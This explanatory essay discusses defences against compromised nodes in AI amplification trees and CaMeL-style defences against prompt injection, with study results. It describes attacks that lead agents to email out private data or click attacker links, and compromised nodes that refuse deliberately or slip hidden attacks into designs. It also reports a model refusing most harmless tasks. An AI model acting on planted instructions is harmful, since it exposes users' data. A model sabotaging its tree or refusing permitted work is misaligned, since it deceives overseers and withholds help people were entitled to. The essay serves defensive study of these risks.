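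A commenter on Saunders's post suggests using a high-bandwidth tree once, to design the procedures that a low-bandwidth tree will follow. A tree of 10^15 nodes might be big enough to do this and still small enough to avoid an attack that would probably occur in a tree of 10^20. But if the first tree is corrupted, its design could contain a hidden attack, which the people checking the design would then read.

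### Reading a file that no node sees

Under a tight limit, no node could read an inspection file. *Meta-execution* is Christiano's proposal for processing an input that no single node sees in full. Nodes exchange short messages containing pointers to things the recipient hasn't looked at. The root might receive "the file with the list of pages [x]" and ask a child which pages in [x] are surveys. That child asks its own children about single pages, and they ask about single sentences. At the bottom, a node may see one word and answer questions about it.

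Suppose that reading some phrase, such as Christiano's example "not playing solitaire", makes any node go wrong. With meta-execution, one node receives "the claim that [x] has property [y]". Another finds that [y] means "does not have property [z]", and others work out what [z] refers to. Together they can understand a sentence containing the phrase without any of them putting the three words together. A node might still write the phrase by chance, so Christiano suggests that nodes vary their wording at random to make it hard for an attacker to force a particular phrase to appear.

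Splitting every text into single words would be very slow. Repeated training could reduce the work, because once a model has learned to handle sentences safely, it can help with paragraphs, which then only need to be split into sentences.

Persuasive arguments are harder to deal with because some node has to judge whether they work. A node could ask "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" without reading any of the three. If the tree still accepts a bad argument, a node may have misjudged a single step, and splitting that step further may help. Alternatively, the nodes may have judged every step correctly, but the argument as a whole looked better than it was. In the worst case, the argument, the record of its evaluation, and any evaluation of that record all look convincing, so further splitting would never expose the problem.

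Christiano finds it hard to think of a plainly wrong argument with this property, and wonders whether an argument that survives so much scrutiny counts as a trick. This seems a little too optimistic, since the same person does all the scrutinising and could have the same blind spot every time.

### How hard is an attack to find?

Christiano uses the term *security amplification* for making a group harder to attack than its members. His argument that this is possible starts by assigning each question a complexity. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest question that can compromise a single node, and let k₀ be the highest complexity among questions too simple to split further.

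Suppose nodes can always split a question more complex than k₀ into strictly simpler ones, and that k₀ is less than k_A, the complexity of the simplest attack on one node. The nodes can then keep splitting a dangerous question until every piece is below k_A. The simplest attack on the whole group of nodes must therefore be more complex than k_A. If the designer builds a larger group out of these groups, the simplest attack on it must be more complex still.

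To define complexity, Christiano imagines choosing a question at random by any method that isn't actively malicious. He might type random letters, or think of something that happened to him and ask about it. Half the time, he first chooses a question at random and then picks one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the chance that this process produces the question Q, its complexity is

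k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. A 20-bit question comes up about once in a million tries. Christiano's two figures, 10^8 and 10^30 questions, correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, and he isn't sure where attacks would begin within that range.

A subquestion is simpler than its parent if many other questions could have led to it. "How fast does steel rust in damp air?" could come from a question about a bridge, a ship or a crane. Let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that could lead to the subquestion Q′, each of which has N subquestions. The random process starts from a parent question half the time and then picks Q′ with probability 1/N, so

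µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

This makes Q′ simpler than any parent that contributes at most 1/(2N) of the sum. With 16 subquestions, that fraction is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so someone who sees only the subquestion must have at most a 1-in-32 chance of guessing its parent. This means the subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

As an illustration, suppose N is 16 and all the possible parents have a complexity of 40 bits.

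| Questions that could have led to Q′ | Complexity of Q′ |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 45 bits |
| 32 | below 40 bits |
| 64 | below 39 bits |
| 1,024 | below 35 bits |

The formula gives no assurance in the first row, where Q′ could be more complex than its parent. An example is a question about the rust on the third girder of a named bridge that the mayor wants open by Friday. To be safe, a node has to remove such details before it asks the question.

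Christiano is sure that this isn't the right definition and expects that somebody can find a better one. The argument also depends on parent nodes being honest. A compromised node can deliberately choose a dangerous subquestion, and the formula doesn't limit how complex its choice may be, so a bandwidth limit would have to.

Splitting could also take far too long. If each level saves one bit, getting from 100 bits to 27 takes 73 levels, and a tree with 16 subquestions per node would have about 10^88 nodes at the bottom. The plan relies on subquestions that save many bits each, or on distillation to replace most of the levels.

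Christiano later added a note that the basic approach still seems plausible to him, but that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own.

### Safe parts and a harmful whole

One objection to meta-execution is that a tree can do something harmful even if no message compromises any node. Nodes that follow pointers and simple rules can together run any computer program. One pointer can stand for the program's memory and another for its current position. A file could therefore contain a program that looks like data, and the tree might run it while each node carries out one harmless step.

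*Return-oriented programming* is a well-known example of this problem in computer security. An attacker who can't add code to a program strings together legitimate fragments of its existing code in a harmful order.

Giving each node less to read may make corruption more likely to spread. A node that reads the whole file might detect that the pages spell out a strange procedure, which is impossible for a node that reads only one word. The designer may have to accept that harmful inputs exist and hope they are hard to find or rarely work.

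### What a node misses when it sees too little

A node that sees little context also has trouble judging whether an answer makes sense, as Ought's judges did when they saw only short quotes from a film review.

People also have skills that they can't split into steps. A translator who reads a whole sentence uses knowledge they can't fully explain. If no node sees the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the tree may be left with advice like "consult an English-to-French dictionary". Christiano accepts this loss, provided the tree can still learn to safely use outside help, such as human translators.

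Christiano is more optimistic about pictures. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. One debater says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, supports this with a claim about two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and keeps making smaller claims until one is about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, which suggests that a tree could recognise a cat from very small pieces. A reader replied that this works only for differences people can put into words, and most people can't say how they tell two similar faces apart.

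A bandwidth limit could let many more ordinary mistakes reach the root. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each parent has ten children, m is 0.3, and the limit lowers the share of wrong answers that parents catch from 70% to 50%. Then bs rises from 0.9 to 1.5, and in a six-level tree the expected number of honest mistakes that reach the root rises from 5.2ε to 32ε. Even if the limit prevented every compromise, it would reduce the total number of bad final answers only if compromised nodes had been causing more than about five times as many of them as honest mistakes had. A designer might still accept the extra mistakes, because a root that tries to open the bridge by any means is worse than one that gets a number wrong.

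Saunders became more nervous about amplification after working through the low-bandwidth version. A high-bandwidth person can use common sense on an odd question, but low-bandwidth nodes need explicit procedures worked out in advance, including for philosophical questions that nobody knows how to settle. Christiano's optimism is mostly about the low-bandwidth version, so Saunders warns against combining it with the intuitive appeal of the high-bandwidth version when judging the whole approach.

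### Rules and refusals

A designer can also keep nodes away from dangerous subjects. In one proposal, the person who provides the training examples follows a rulebook that might forbid open-ended computer searches and require the reply "I can't safely answer that" to questions about politics or decision theory, the subject most likely to lead to credible threats. A model that learns from these examples should follow the same rules. Because the rules can exclude whole subjects, the designer doesn't need to know exactly which questions are dangerous.

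Critics doubt that the model would always obey the rules. A future question may give it a stronger reason to break them than any question in training did, and the training examples don't determine what it will do then. The rules also restrict what a node may write without changing its goals, so a node that is trying to save the world by replying "42" will look for another way to send the message.

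The excluded subjects may also be the ones where people most need help. Moral and social progress involves politics, and somebody negotiating with a rival may have to answer questions about threats even if the tree excludes them. The proposal's defender replied that a first, limited system only has to help researchers build a better one, which could then handle politics. He was less comfortable excluding decision theory, since researchers may need it to build the better system.

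A refusal is usually better than a false answer, just as a missing report was better than a false one in the tests by Wolf and colleagues. But if every parent that receives a refusal also refuses, a large tree will almost never answer. If parents simply ignore missing answers, a compromised girder node can refuse on purpose, and the root will reopen the bridge based only on the answers about the deck and the piers. For a question about safety, the root should probably keep the bridge closed until it has all three answers.

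### A second node that reads the working

A parent node usually sees only its child's answer, which can leave out doubts that appear in the child's reasoning. Some of Luo and colleagues' models left out doubts in this way. A second node that reads the child's reasoning could catch such cases. It could also look for signs that the child has stopped trying to answer its question, and remove the child from the tree if it finds them.

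Inspecting every node roughly doubles the work. A designer could avoid most of the extra work by inspecting only the nodes near the root. In the tree of 1,111,111 nodes, the root and the three levels below it contain 1,111 nodes, or 0.1% of the total, and every answer from further down has to pass through them. But an inspector there would see the girder node calculate correctly from a false figure for rust. It would be more likely to catch a compromise that has spread to those levels than a mistake made at the bottom.

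Like Christiano's filter, the inspector has to read the strange text, which may compromise the inspector too. If it could reply only "keep" or "remove", it couldn't pass the text on, but a compromised inspector could still keep bad nodes and remove good ones.

Another suggestion is to screen each question before a node reads it by having two AI systems debate whether it is too manipulative, with a person as the judge. The hope is that the honest side wins, but a debater wins by convincing the judge, and a system that can manipulate a node can perhaps manipulate the judge too.

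### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Recent systems apply a similar idea to protect AI agents that read emails, websites and databases from *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in a document and the model reading it follows them. CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides each agent into two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents and fills in values, but can't take any actions. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from.

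For the bridge, the planner might write this program before anyone opens the inspection file.

1. Get the strengths of the girders, deck and piers, each as a number of tonnes.
2. Find the smallest.
3. Answer "reopen" if it is at least 37.5, and "keep closed" otherwise.

The strange text can't add a fourth step, such as writing to the mayor, because the planner never receives it. This separation rules out that form of manipulation whatever the text contains, while keeping messages short only makes manipulation harder.

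Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that giving every node its own copy of CaMeL doesn't protect a whole tree. They built a system in which one agent passes work to two others, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both followed their original programs. But the agent in charge copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated its parent's message as a trusted request, so its planner added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

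Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They prove that if any tool in a tree of two or more agents returns untrusted data, and the agents can use one result in their next request, then some user request will let that data affect an agent's plan.

Multi-CaMeL, a proposed remedy, gives each parent two channels to its child. One carries instructions, and the software blocks any instruction that depends on tool output. The other carries data, which the child's planner can refer to by name but can't read. For example, the root could tell the deck node to "use the steel date in variable A", and any manipulative text stored in A would never reach the deck node's planner.

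The researchers tested five models on 949 attacks each. They measured the cost separately, on 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacks.

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Loss in completed tasks, average | – | 21.6 points | 24.8 points |
| Loss in completed tasks, two strongest models | – | 13.4 points | about 14 points |

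Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. Such attacks were so rare that the second channel made little difference to the average, though an attacker who knew about the gap could target it. The second channel's effect on completed tasks was within the margin of error for every model, and most of the loss in completed tasks comes from CaMeL itself.

That loss is larger than some descriptions of CaMeL suggest. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls CaMeL's task performance "comparable" to an unprotected agent's, but this refers to an easier setting with a single agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that work on such designs mainly counts completed tasks. At least one of these designs has the user approve risky uses of data, and counting completed tasks wouldn't show how much of the user's time this takes.

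The attacks were also fairly easy for the newest models to resist. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 without any protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a model have had some success against every leading model in a large test. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test, which gives some idea of how much useful work could be lost under a cautious rule about refusals.

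A planner that can't read the answers has to anticipate every question it might need to ask. This would be a serious restriction in amplification, where the person thinks of each subquestion after reading the previous answer. If the girder node reports that the type of steel is unknown, a person would ask who made the steel, but a CaMeL planner can ask that only if its program already allows for that reply.

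This problem is extreme for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a complete program with a branch for each thing that might appear. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for tasks with emails and calendars. Leading models kept at most 57% of their usual performance, although some small models improved by up to 19% with the more careful plans.

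A less restrictive approach is to let the planner see the trusted parts of a page. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Jagielski, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) uses a web page's structure to find the parts that strangers could have written, and blanks them out before the agent sees the page. This suits a shop's website, where customers write the reviews but the shop controls the buttons. A girder node's answer has no such structure, because "44 t" and the reasons for it come from the same source.

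### False answers still get through

Isolation prevents untrusted text from adding steps to a program, but the text can still supply false values. If the quarantined model outputs 44 t for the girders, the bridge program still returns "reopen".

Foerster and colleagues call a deliberate version of this *branch steering*. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The planner has sensibly included a step that closes cookie notices, so the agent follows its program exactly when it clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website.

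Researchers tried two defences: comparing what the model sees with the page's underlying code, and asking a different model to confirm the first model's answer. They also designed an attack on each. The attack on the first defence uses a fake notice that appears both in the page's code and on the screen. The attack on the second makes tiny changes to an image, which can make the first model give a false answer that looks right to the other model. They expect any defence against branch steering on a screen to be probabilistic, because a click has no fixed meaning that a strict rule could check.

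A number of tonnes has a fixed meaning, so the program for the bridge could check that it falls within a set range, but 44 t would still pass. Without a planner that reads the girder node's explanation, nothing in the tree could query the survey's date.
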